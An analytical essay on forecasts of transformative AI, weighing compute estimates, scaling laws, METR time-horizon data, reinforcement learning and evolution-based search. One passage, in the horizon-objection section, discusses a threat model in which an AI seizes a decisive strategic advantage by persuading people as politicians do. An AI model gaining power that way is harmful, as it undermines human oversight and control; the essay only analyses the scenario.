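Some forecasters expect developers to overcome the limit on training data. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, notes that data needs to grow only with the square root of compute. He adds that models could write their own training text or learn concepts better from several kinds of data at once. Patel's invented believer argues that a model can learn from its own output if it is better at judging reasoning than at producing it. The sceptic replies that nobody had yet shown that such training gives a model new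 abilities. Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains, which supports the believer's view. But *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) warns that generated text lacks the diversity of human language.

In the 2021 hypothetical, researchers would have 10^35 FLOP and a strong motive to generate data. A project might well find a way to do so, but it would rely on a method that hardly existed in 2020, and the simple formula 6 × N × D would no longer describe how much compute it used.

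### The Direct Approach

A lower loss does not obviously make a model transformative. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to link the two, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It makes no comparisons with the brain and assumes that indistinguishability implies competence: if experts cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good as the scientists at writing them.

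The excess loss measures exactly this kind of difference. Suppose that a judge reads a text and wants to know whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token of human text gives an ideal judge, on average, evidence for the human author equal to the model's excess loss, L − E. If the excess is 0.31, a few tokens settle the question. If it is 0.008, the judge has to read much further. Someone who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs about 1.76 units of evidence on average. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor s. The number of tokens that a judge needs is then roughly:

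k = s × 1.76 / (L − E)

In a later interactive version, Epoch AI used a median slowdown of 53, from a poll of its staff. With that value, a judge would need about 300 tokens to confidently recognize text from a model of GPT-3's size and data as machine-written, and about 12,000 for text from GPT-7. The average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so GPT-7 could write two before the judge could tell. For a model limited to 4 × 10^14 tokens of data, the judge would need 2,800 tokens, or half a paper.

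The calculation can also start from a required length and give the compute needed. Epoch AI's staff were 80% confident that the length needed for a model to be transformative is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The geometric mean of this range is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers. For that length, with a slowdown of 53 and the best split of compute between model size and training data, the formula gives almost exactly 10^35 FLOP.

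That number is very sensitive to its inputs, which weakens its seemingly striking support for the budget. Excess loss falls only as compute to the power of −0.15, so making the text ten times longer before the judge is sure takes about three million times as much compute. A tenfold error in the slowdown factor changes the answer by the same amount, and the staff's 15th and 85th percentiles for that factor, 10 and 290, differ almost thirtyfold. Using the corrected coefficients from *Chinchilla Scaling* in the same calculation lowers the result by two to three orders of magnitude.

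Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as a soft upper limit because a model can be competent without imitating people, as a program can play excellent Go in a style no human would use. To allow for this, Epoch AI shifts its distribution down, which turns 10^35 into about 10^32. Barnett's own estimate is also centred near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is normal, 10^35 FLOP has an 84% chance of being enough. With 2020 algorithms, assuming efficiency has tripled each year since, the chance is about 70%. These estimates cover every way of building transformative AI, so the chance for language models alone should be somewhat lower.

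There are also reasons to doubt that this is an upper limit. The formula comes from ordinary web text, and scientific writing may be harder to learn. Barnett suggests adding two OOMs for this, and still concludes that fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to train a model whose writing is roughly indistinguishable from a person's over more than the length of an average paper. A more basic problem is that the months of work behind a paper leave little trace in its text, so a model could learn to write convincing papers about experiments without learning to choose or run them. The assumption that indistinguishability implies competence is safest when the judge can check the results as well as read them.

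Barnett and Besiroglu proposed tests that could narrow the range, such as revealing text to trained readers word by word and recording when they become sure of its origin. They also suggested checking the method on chess and Go, where we know how much compute it took to reach human level.

### The noise objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the idea of amplification, thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for transformative AI by some route. But in a 2021 exchange with Kokotajlo on LessWrong, he said he did not expect Amp(GPT-7) to work.

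Christiano's reason was that language contains both signal, which a clever enough model could predict, and noise, which no model could, such as the name a novelist will give a minor character. He thought that GPT-3 was still learning mostly from signal, since its loss kept falling smoothly. He guessed that for a model nine OOMs bigger, noise would be overwhelming and training very expensive. Building such a model might achieve a given level of ability, but he thought it would be a very bad way to get there and that researchers would do something smarter.

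The Chinchilla formula, published a year later, suggests that noise dominates the loss sooner than Kokotajlo guessed. The irreducible part, E = 1.69, is already about 85% of the loss of a model like GPT-3, and would be more than 99% of GPT-7's. The formula also contradicts his inference from the 2020 scaling laws that GPT-7 would have about a quarter of GPT-3's loss, because no model's loss can fall below E. Each halving of the loss above E takes about 90 times as much compute.

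However, the share of noise is a poor measure of what a model still has to learn. An excess of 0.008 per token adds up to about 44 units of evidence over a paper of 5,600 tokens, and an ideal judge needs fewer than two. The small remaining signal includes whatever holds a long argument together. Christiano's objection is therefore stronger as a claim about how much compute further learning takes than as a claim that learning stops.

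One of Kokotajlo's two replies was that "it may work but we'll do something smarter" does not count as failure. This is right for a fixed budget. If GPT-7 needs 10^34 FLOP and a smarter method needs 10^31, both fit within the budget, and the smarter method only makes success more likely.

His other reply was that he cared more about the "Amp", the program that organises the calls, than the "7". This program has far fewer parameters than the model it calls. If the amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters, as in Cotra's formula, the program should need relatively few long tasks to learn from. The model would learn short steps from text, where feedback is immediate, and the search for a good program would only have to discover how to combine them. Kokotajlo thought that people may make long plans in much the same way, since nobody gets many lifetimes of practice at it.

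If he is right, the Direct Approach sets too strict a requirement. It requires the model to stay coherent over a whole paper in one continuous stream of text, while a bureaucracy can split the paper into pieces and check each one. The disagreement is therefore about how many important tasks can be split this way. Fact-checking clearly can, but this is less clear for coming up with a new scientific idea, which may require keeping many facts in mind at once.

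Kokotajlo later said the route might also fail because the scaling laws break, as they arguably did for LSTMs, an older type of language network. He put the chance that they break within the first six extra OOMs at about 20%, and the chance that Amp(GPT-7) fails if they do at about 80%.

### Pretraining and agent teams in 2025 and 2026

The scaling laws have held so far. In late 2023, Patel's sceptic pointed to Google's Gemini Ultra, which had an estimated five times the compute of GPT-4 but scored about the same on standard tests. This was weak evidence of a plateau, because under the Chinchilla formula five times the compute lowers the excess loss by only about a fifth. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that more compute, power and data had "consistently led to better performance".

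The evidence that lower loss brings greater ability has also improved. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that scores on several popular tests follow a simple power law in the training budget when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. Fitting scores directly to the training budget predicted the performance of larger models better than the usual method, which first predicts the loss and then the score.

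This is evidence against an early break, but much weaker evidence about what happens at 10^35 FLOP. Grok-3's 10^26 FLOP covered about half of Kokotajlo's first six OOMs and a quarter of the full twelve. The general record also mixes the effects of pretraining (learning to predict text) with those of the training that follows, so we can't tell from it whether pretraining alone kept its returns. The data limit has also only begun to matter. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032.

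The evidence on amplification is more dramatic. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes their work as a closed loop of construction, correction and verification, which is close to the bureaucracy Kokotajlo had in mind.

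The run was tiny compared with Kokotajlo's search. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 agent-years. Kokotajlo's 2.5 billion runs of three years each amount to almost eight billion agent-years, and even the version with 1,000 tokens per call amounts to about six million. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the computation cost millions of dollars. At Barnett's 2023 price of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a few million dollars buys about 10^24 FLOP, only a few times the training compute of GPT-3. Newer chips would provide more, but still about ten OOMs less than 10^35. If a team this small can solve a problem this hard, nostalgebraist's worry that the scheme might need an unknown and enormous number of runs is much less serious.

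It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the team. OpenAI used an internal model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its public flagship, and a single copy with more time might have done much of the work. The origin of the method is also disputed. According to ClawBeat, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that their own earlier research, which they had entered into OpenAI's coding tool, may have influenced the result. The model also drew on six years of ideas about training developed since 2020. The run supports Kokotajlo's claim that organised calls can achieve a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that a model built with 2020 techniques would have been good enough for this approach to work.

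Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because a proof checker can reject a wrong answer using almost no compute. Kokotajlo's search has to rank thousands of bureaucracies in every generation, each after three subjective years of work. A computer can do this ranking for proofs and much of programming. If the goal is a profitable company or a new drug, the project would need either a sufficiently realistic simulation of the world or a great many real trials, and the 10^35 FLOP estimate includes neither.

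## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Amp(GPT-7) gets through a long task by splitting it into short calls. A project could instead train the network directly on long tasks with reinforcement learning. The model acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training then adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. This can produce strategies that no person has demonstrated, and the model generates its own data by playing, so the shortage of text that limits GPT-7 does not apply. But the model learns little from each attempt. While a language model gets feedback on every token, a model playing StarCraft may get one win or loss after thousands of actions, with no indication of which actions mattered.

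### OmegaStar

Kokotajlo's version of this route is OmegaStar. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* he starts from AlphaStar, which has about 10^8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. A network ten million times larger has 10^15, roughly the size of a human brain. It plays all 30,000 games in the library of Steam, an online shop for computer games, and spends as long on each as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft:

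10^23 FLOP × 10^7 × 30,000 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP

Kokotajlo rounds this down to 10^34, "a mere 10%" of the budget, but the actual share is 30%. The other 7 × 10^34 FLOP goes to further "games". In these, OmegaStar learns to predict the next word of everything on the internet, the hidden parts of images and the later parts of videos. It also learns to keep billions of people engaged in chat.

Predicting text takes little of the compute budget. Kokotajlo cites an estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen that a brain-sized transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, would predict words as well as a person after 10^30 FLOP of training. Lukas Finnveden, who read a draft, found the extrapolation odd. He thought 10^27 FLOP might be enough for the benchmarks closest to word prediction if progress continued as before. If progress slowed, he thought one of them might take about 10^30 FLOP.

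How much useful data the games provide depends on how much they have in common. The factor of 10^7 covers only the extra compute needed to run and adjust a larger network, so OmegaStar gets no more practice at any one game than AlphaStar had. Kokotajlo justifies this by arguing that larger models need less data to reach a given level of skill. But a larger network needs more data to make full use of its size. Under Cotra's scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.8, a network 10^7 times larger should get about 400,000 times as much data. If skills transfer freely between games, OmegaStar gets 30,000 times AlphaStar's data, about a thirteenth of what it should get. If skills don't transfer, it gets only AlphaStar's amount of data for each of 30,000 separate skills, and it might become very good at every game on Steam and at nothing else. Kokotajlo wrote only that "maybe" it would begin to transfer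 what it learned.

Kokotajlo also assumes that training stays stable at this size. Networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. He would switch between games often so that none is absent for long. Another risk is vanishing gradients, where the training signal fades as it passes back through the network. Some of the people he consulted worried that this could make a larger reinforcement learning model worse than a small one, but all of them still thought the larger model would probably learn from less data. The budget is large enough to find such faults early, since a network 300 times smaller could play every game for 10^32 FLOP, which is what an ordinary academic project has in the hypothetical.

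*Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* raises the question of where the rewards come from. If people have to write a reward for each game by hand, 30,000 games would take a lot of work. The review found that AlphaStar, the model for the whole scheme, had used imitation learning from human games. Imitation removes some of this work, but a project would then need recordings of people playing most of the games. It also gave AlphaStar a head start from human behaviour.

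Stein-Perlman asked how OmegaStar would transform anything, a question that would remain even if it succeeded completely at games. Kokotajlo answered that it would be an APS system, able to automate a significant fraction of the economy and speed up AI research. To check this, he suggested listing the skills such a system needs, then asking whether the training rewards those skills, whether the network is large enough to hold them, and whether the training lasts long enough. OmegaStar does well on size. It is much less clear whether its training rewards the right skills, because strategy games reward planning and bluffing, but few games reward anything like running an experiment.

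### The horizon objection

A scientific project or a company takes years to show whether it has worked, whereas most games last minutes or hours. By Cotra's formula, training a brain-sized network takes about 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon length, which is the amount of experience needed for one informative signal. The budget of 10^35 FLOP is therefore enough for a horizon of 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. If each signal takes a billion steps at one step per second, the horizon is about 32 years and training takes 10^39 FLOP, 10,000 times the budget.

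A commenter on the 2021 review applied this reasoning to OmegaStar. Winning a war might take billions of actions, compared with thousands for a game of StarCraft, and each moment in the real world presents far more sensory input than a moment in a game. The commenter thought that each difference adds a few orders of magnitude, bringing the total closer to Cotra's estimates. If compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, going from a thousand steps to a billion raises the estimate from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^40 FLOP. That is close to Cotra's figure for rerunning evolution, even without accounting for the richer input.

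This correction applies to a system that could seize a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. The commenter was asking what it would take to build such a system, but transformative AI does not have to be that capable. The commenter also thought Kokotajlo had made a strong case for "something crazy happening by 2030" and a weaker one for an AI takeover by then.

Kokotajlo tentatively endorsed the commenter's summary of his three replies. First, he expects a network that has learned tens of thousands of games, each a thousand steps long, to gain much of the ability to plan over a billion steps without training on tasks that long. Second, he thinks the richer sensory input does not matter because the system would not need to control robots. Third, he thinks taking over requires fewer steps and abilities than people assume, because a system could gain power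 by persuading people, as politicians and chief executives do. The commenter answered that a system might need a detailed model of the physical world even if it never moved a robot, and judged that the first reply did less to close the gap than the other two.

For transformative AI the balance is different. A system that does research at a computer can also do without robots, but persuasion is no substitute for finding out whether a drug works. What matters most is whether skill at short tasks makes long ones cheaper to learn. Training compute can be split into two parts:

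C = C_short + n × T × c

C_short is the compute for everything the network learns from quick feedback. Long attempts use the remaining compute, n × T × c, where n is the number of attempts, T is the number of steps in each, and c is the compute per step. This remainder grows in proportion to T only if n stays the same. Cotra's formula calculates the required n from the size of the network, giving about 2.6 × 10^14 attempts for 10^15 parameters.

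The leftover 7 × 10^34 FLOP would not be enough for that many. At six FLOP per parameter per step and one step per second, a year-long attempt takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the project could run roughly 370 billion of them, 700 times too few by Cotra's rule. Even so, 370 billion years of practice is a great deal for a network that can already read, write and play 30,000 games. If short tasks reduce n a thousandfold, the budget is enough, provided the project has realistic environments for the network to practise in.

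### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has collected the best-known data on how models cope with longer tasks. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed people with suitable expertise on a range of software and reasoning tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. Human time predicted the results well. The models of early 2025 completed almost every task that takes people less than four minutes, and fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours. METR fits a curve of this form:

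probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the trained model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is different from Cotra's horizon length, which is the delay before a model gets feedback during training.

METR first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. In a revision with more long tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

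The growth rate is better established than the horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take people. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. This possible bias is untested and could affect the doubling time too.

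A doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons therefore took less improvement in AI ability than the growth from one hour to a day.

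To see how this bears on the horizon objection, suppose a model has a trillion parameters and is trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold that Grok-3 was the first to pass. The training run would cover about 1.7 × 10^14 tokens. Cotra's rule requires about 10^12 data points for a network of this size. If each data point had to be a complete attempt at a day-long task, each attempt could be only 170 tokens long, about a paragraph. With a tenth of the parameters, each attempt could be about 10,000 tokens long, still far too short for a day of programming. So models can learn to do day-long tasks without anywhere near as many day-long attempts as the rule requires.

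The trend over time is harder to interpret. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year and algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year, so effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) has grown about twelvefold a year. Time horizons have recently grown at roughly the same rate, tenfold a year, but in the years before 2024 they only tripled each year, even though compute was growing about as fast then as it has recently. The recent match may be a coincidence, or a result of companies turning to reinforcement learning.

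Long tasks may also require less long-range learning than their length suggests. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. An agent with a one-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of such a mistake per hour, and one with a 27-hour horizon has a 2.5% chance. An agent could improve from the first level to the second entirely by learning to avoid and repair local mistakes, and in software, feedback on those mistakes comes within minutes.

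Some evidence suggests that METR's horizons overstate what models can do in ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If the internal figures are the better guide, models have so far learned to do tasks of perhaps an hour where the extrapolations imply a day or more, and the case against Cotra's rule is weaker by the same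 factor.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of the central hope behind OmegaStar, that a general system could learn a new game quickly. Its interactive games come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that standard set-up.

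Cotra's example of a skill that might need a long horizon was learning an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Models have now come close to this in at least one set of games. The 30-point gap between the two set-ups shows that the software around the model still matters a good deal.

However, this transfer went in the opposite direction from the one Kokotajlo needs. OmegaStar is supposed to learn from games and apply what it has learned to the world. GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals learned from text, then from training on mathematics, code and other tasks, and applied what they had learned to games. The games are also short, so success at them is evidence that a model can learn quickly in a new setting, but only indirect evidence that it can carry out a plan lasting months.

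### Does reinforcement learning scale?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to use compute on language models. His main evidence was a pair of charts showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Giving o1 100 times as much compute to think with raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute on reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much training compute. Results from o1's successor, o3, fit the same pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000 times.

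Ord then converted this to the scale of pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 increased pretraining compute about 100-fold. Other researchers had estimated that a model needs roughly 1,000 times as much thinking to match the gain from one such step. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking does for the same gain, Ord concluded that matching one step takes about a million times as much reinforcement learning. One reason reinforcement learning needs a larger increase than pretraining is that it gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as predicting text does.

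He also found that training an ordinary model to be a reasoning model improved its answers somewhat at a fixed length, but most of the benefit came from letting it use chains of thought about 30 times longer. This longer reasoning takes extra compute every time the model runs.

Companies had made rapid progress anyway because they began with so little reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that they were already equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord therefore thought that reinforcement learning could not deliver many more gains without a large increase in total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, similarly forecast that growth in time horizons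 would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of compute.

Some commenters on Ord's essay objected to his view that pretraining had stalled as well. One pointed out that GPT-4.5, a larger model that many people found disappointing, scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on the SWE-Bench programming test. This commenter thought OpenAI had moved its spending to reinforcement learning because gains were cheaper there, not because pretraining had stopped working. Ord replied that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 had impressed people much less than earlier steps, and that lower prediction error need not bring equally large practical gains.

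Progress since then has not obviously slowed. A year after the essay, horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the original trend. METR had estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days in January, but it changed its tasks between the two estimates, so the difference may not be a real slowdown. Continued growth does not refute Ord, who expected further gains from longer thinking. Better training methods could also have improved the exchange rate he calculated from o1 and o3.

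Ord's argument is less of a problem for a fixed budget of 10^35 FLOP than for a company. Pretraining runs short of public text at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and scaling reinforcement learning from that level to the full budget is a two-million-fold increase. By Ord's exchange rate, this gives slightly more than one step like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The increase would be absurdly expensive for any real company, but in the hypothetical the compute is already available and has few better uses. The exchange rate comes from a single mathematics competition, over at most four orders of magnitude, and may not hold for six more.

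Ord treats the finding about longer reasoning as a sign that reinforcement learning adds little intelligence, which may be fair for short exam questions. But on a long task, the ability to keep working productively for 30 times longer is most of what a model needs to learn. The finding therefore gives some support to Kokotajlo's view that a model can learn persistence without separate training for each task length.

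### The head start from pretraining

All the agents in these tests began with pretraining on an enormous amount of text, so they did not learn long tasks from scratch. The text included project plans, bug reports, laboratory protocols and accounts of what went wrong. People spent months or years finding out which approaches worked and then wrote down the results, and a model can learn from that record one token at a time. The model's training compute does not include the long feedback loops that people went through to produce the record.

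A network that started with random parameters and played only games would have no such record to learn from. Cotra's multiplication by horizon length might be roughly right for that network, and no result from 2025 or 2026 tests this. Kokotajlo's full design does include reading the whole internet, although he added this mainly to use up the leftover budget. Recent evidence suggests that the reading could matter more than the 30,000 games. A project with the ideas of 2020 could have combined text prediction and reinforcement learning in one network, as OmegaStar does, but the methods that made the combination work well for long reasoning came later.

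Pretraining helps least on tasks where people have left little useful record or where nobody can check the result quickly. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last. But the horizon objection was made for tasks like choosing a research direction, where the reward may come a year later and there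 are few intermediate results to learn from. Choosing research directions is also a large part of what a system would have to do to transform science.

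## Search by simulated evolution and automated design

Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it gets even worse feedback than a model trained on year-long tasks. An animal's whole life gives only one noisy signal, the number of offspring it leaves. Two of Kokotajlo's programmes imitate natural selection by generating variants, testing them in simulation, keeping the best and repeating. Crystal Nights does this with minds and Skunkworks with engineering designs. Kokotajlo included Crystal Nights in case neural networks lack some essential ingredient that making them larger would not supply.

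### The cost of repeating evolution

To calculate her evolution anchor, Cotra took the average ancestor to be about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 such animals alive at once and 10^4 FLOP/s in each. That makes 10^25 FLOP/s for the planet. Over a billion years, or 3.2 × 10^16 seconds, the total is:

10^25 FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10^16 s ≈ 3 × 10^41 FLOP

Cotra estimates that evolution took 600 million years, which gives 2 × 10^41 FLOP, and she rounds this to 10^41. At this rate, 10^35 FLOP would simulate about 300 years of evolution. A project with this budget therefore has to be at least a million times more efficient than nature.

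In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had earlier counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then added a factor of ten for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. The compute needed to simulate a neuron ranges from about 1 FLOP/s, for models that treat groups of neurons as units, to about 10^10 FLOP/s, for models that divide each neuron into many compartments. They calculated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

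These are rates, and over the year they add up to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The lower figure appears to be an error. With 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, a billionfold speed-up takes 10^34 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP over the year, which matches the calculation from nematodes. At the upper end, a project would need to reduce the compute required by a factor of more than 10^16. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes a thermodynamic estimate of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, which would still require a reduction by a factor of about 180,000.

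All these totals leave out the compute needed to simulate the creatures' environment. Cotra thought the environment would probably take less compute than the brains, since game-playing systems and the games they play use roughly similar amounts. One commenter on her report calculated that 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would provide about 10^12 FLOP/s, comparable to a good graphics card, for each 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface. Dividing the same compute among 10^21 worms would leave only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm, far too little to simulate a detailed environment for each one.

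Another critic argued that selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, so the simulation should model molecules, not just neurons. At one operation per second for each of 10^44 atoms, the total would be around 10^60 FLOP. But an exact copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning to work better and need less compute.

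### Where a millionfold saving could come from

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo would start the simulation with large-brained land animals that already reproduce sexually, which he thinks could plausibly save at least one or two OOMs. Skipping the early years saves little, because land vertebrates have existed for more than half of the 600 million years. Leaving out most of the other animals saves much more. According to Shulman and Bostrom, fewer than ten million people were alive at any time before agriculture. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their brains together performed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Cotra's figure for the planet. Simple scripts would then have to replace the prey, predators and parasites.

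Kokotajlo would also give the creatures traits that biology does not allow. They could come back to life after dying or pass parts of their trained brains on to their young, and a large brain would not require extra food or make birth dangerous. In nature, greater intelligence often takes more energy and slows growth, and animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Inherited learning could be the largest of these gains, since each generation would not have to learn everything from scratch. It would also make Crystal Nights more like ordinary neural network training, which it was supposed not to depend on.

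The designers could also intervene in evolution by stopping contests that help individuals but not the species, such as the race for larger antlers, and by disturbing a population that has stopped improving. Shulman and Bostrom cite two inefficiencies in natural evolution, the selection that goes into the contest between immune systems and parasites and the continued production of mutations that are always lethal. Kokotajlo would also raise the mutation rate, but only up to a point, because most mutations are harmful and too many destroy earlier progress.

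Lastly, the project could select directly for intelligence. Kokotajlo imagines monoliths that dispense food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles, and compares the speed of dog breeding with that of wolf evolution. Cotra argues that survival is a noisy test of cleverness, because a clever animal can die in a flood, and that a designed test could tell two similar animals apart after far fewer lives.

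Kokotajlo gives a number only for the head start. If that saves two OOMs, the other changes have to save at least four, for example through three independent gains of about 25-fold each. But free brain growth and puzzle monoliths are not fully independent. Both strengthen selection for intelligence, so multiplying their full effects would count some of the gain twice. Shulman and Bostrom could find no basis for an estimate and wrote that the total might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". They doubted that the savings would be large enough, but they were comparing the compute required with what real computers could do. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s and would have needed about 300 billion years to perform 10^35 FLOP.

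Within the budget, a run of one million simulated years could use 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Half of that would support 1.6 million creatures with human-sized brains. The other half would simulate about 160,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Tunisia, at the commenter's level of detail. This is much smaller than the planet-sized world Kokotajlo describes, but it would be an enormous breeding programme.

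### Starting from a chimpanzee

Whether a million years is enough depends mainly on the starting point. In his exchange with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo asked how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would need to produce another species as intelligent as humans. He argued that if the answer is less than a trillion, Crystal Nights should succeed when it starts with something about as smart as a chimpanzee.

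The compute roughly supports this figure. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, so simulating ten years of its activity takes about 10^23 FLOP, and a trillion such lives would use the whole budget. Natural selection may well have needed fewer lives. The human line separated from the chimpanzee line about six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. With a population of one million, that is 240 billion lives. A project that already had a simulated chimpanzee might therefore succeed without improving on natural selection.

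Carlsmith answered that the argument depended very heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo had suggested that OmegaStar would arguably be as smart as a chimpanzee, since people talking with it would very likely think it smarter. Carlsmith thought this was a bad test because GPT-3 would plausibly pass it and chimpanzees cannot talk. He added that if OmegaStar were that smart, a project would be much less likely to need anything like a rerun of evolution.

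Kokotajlo accepted that GPT-3 is more impressive than a chimpanzee in some ways and less impressive in others, and that OmegaStar might be similar. If so, an easy path from chimpanzee to human would not imply an easy path from OmegaStar to human-level AI. He kept the weaker claim that such a path looks more plausible the more ways a system seems smarter than a chimpanzee.

Another reason to accept Carlsmith's objection is that, although small genetic changes did turn an ape's brain into a human one, nobody has comparable evidence about a trained network. If the project has to evolve its chimpanzee-level system from something much simpler, it again needs most of the millionfold saving.

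### How lucky was evolution?

The compute needed for one rerun of evolution is the right estimate only if one rerun would usually succeed. If intelligence evolves on one in N planets with life, the expected compute is N times as high. We cannot simply infer N from our own planet's history, because every civilisation that asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if this happens on only one planet in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

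Philosophers disagree about whether our own evolution is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some relevant kind. Since all evolved observers see that intelligence evolved, our seeing it too is no evidence that it was easy. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence also favours, other things equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist. Someone who starts with even odds between easy evolution and the one-in-10^1000 case then becomes almost certain that it was easy. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no data.

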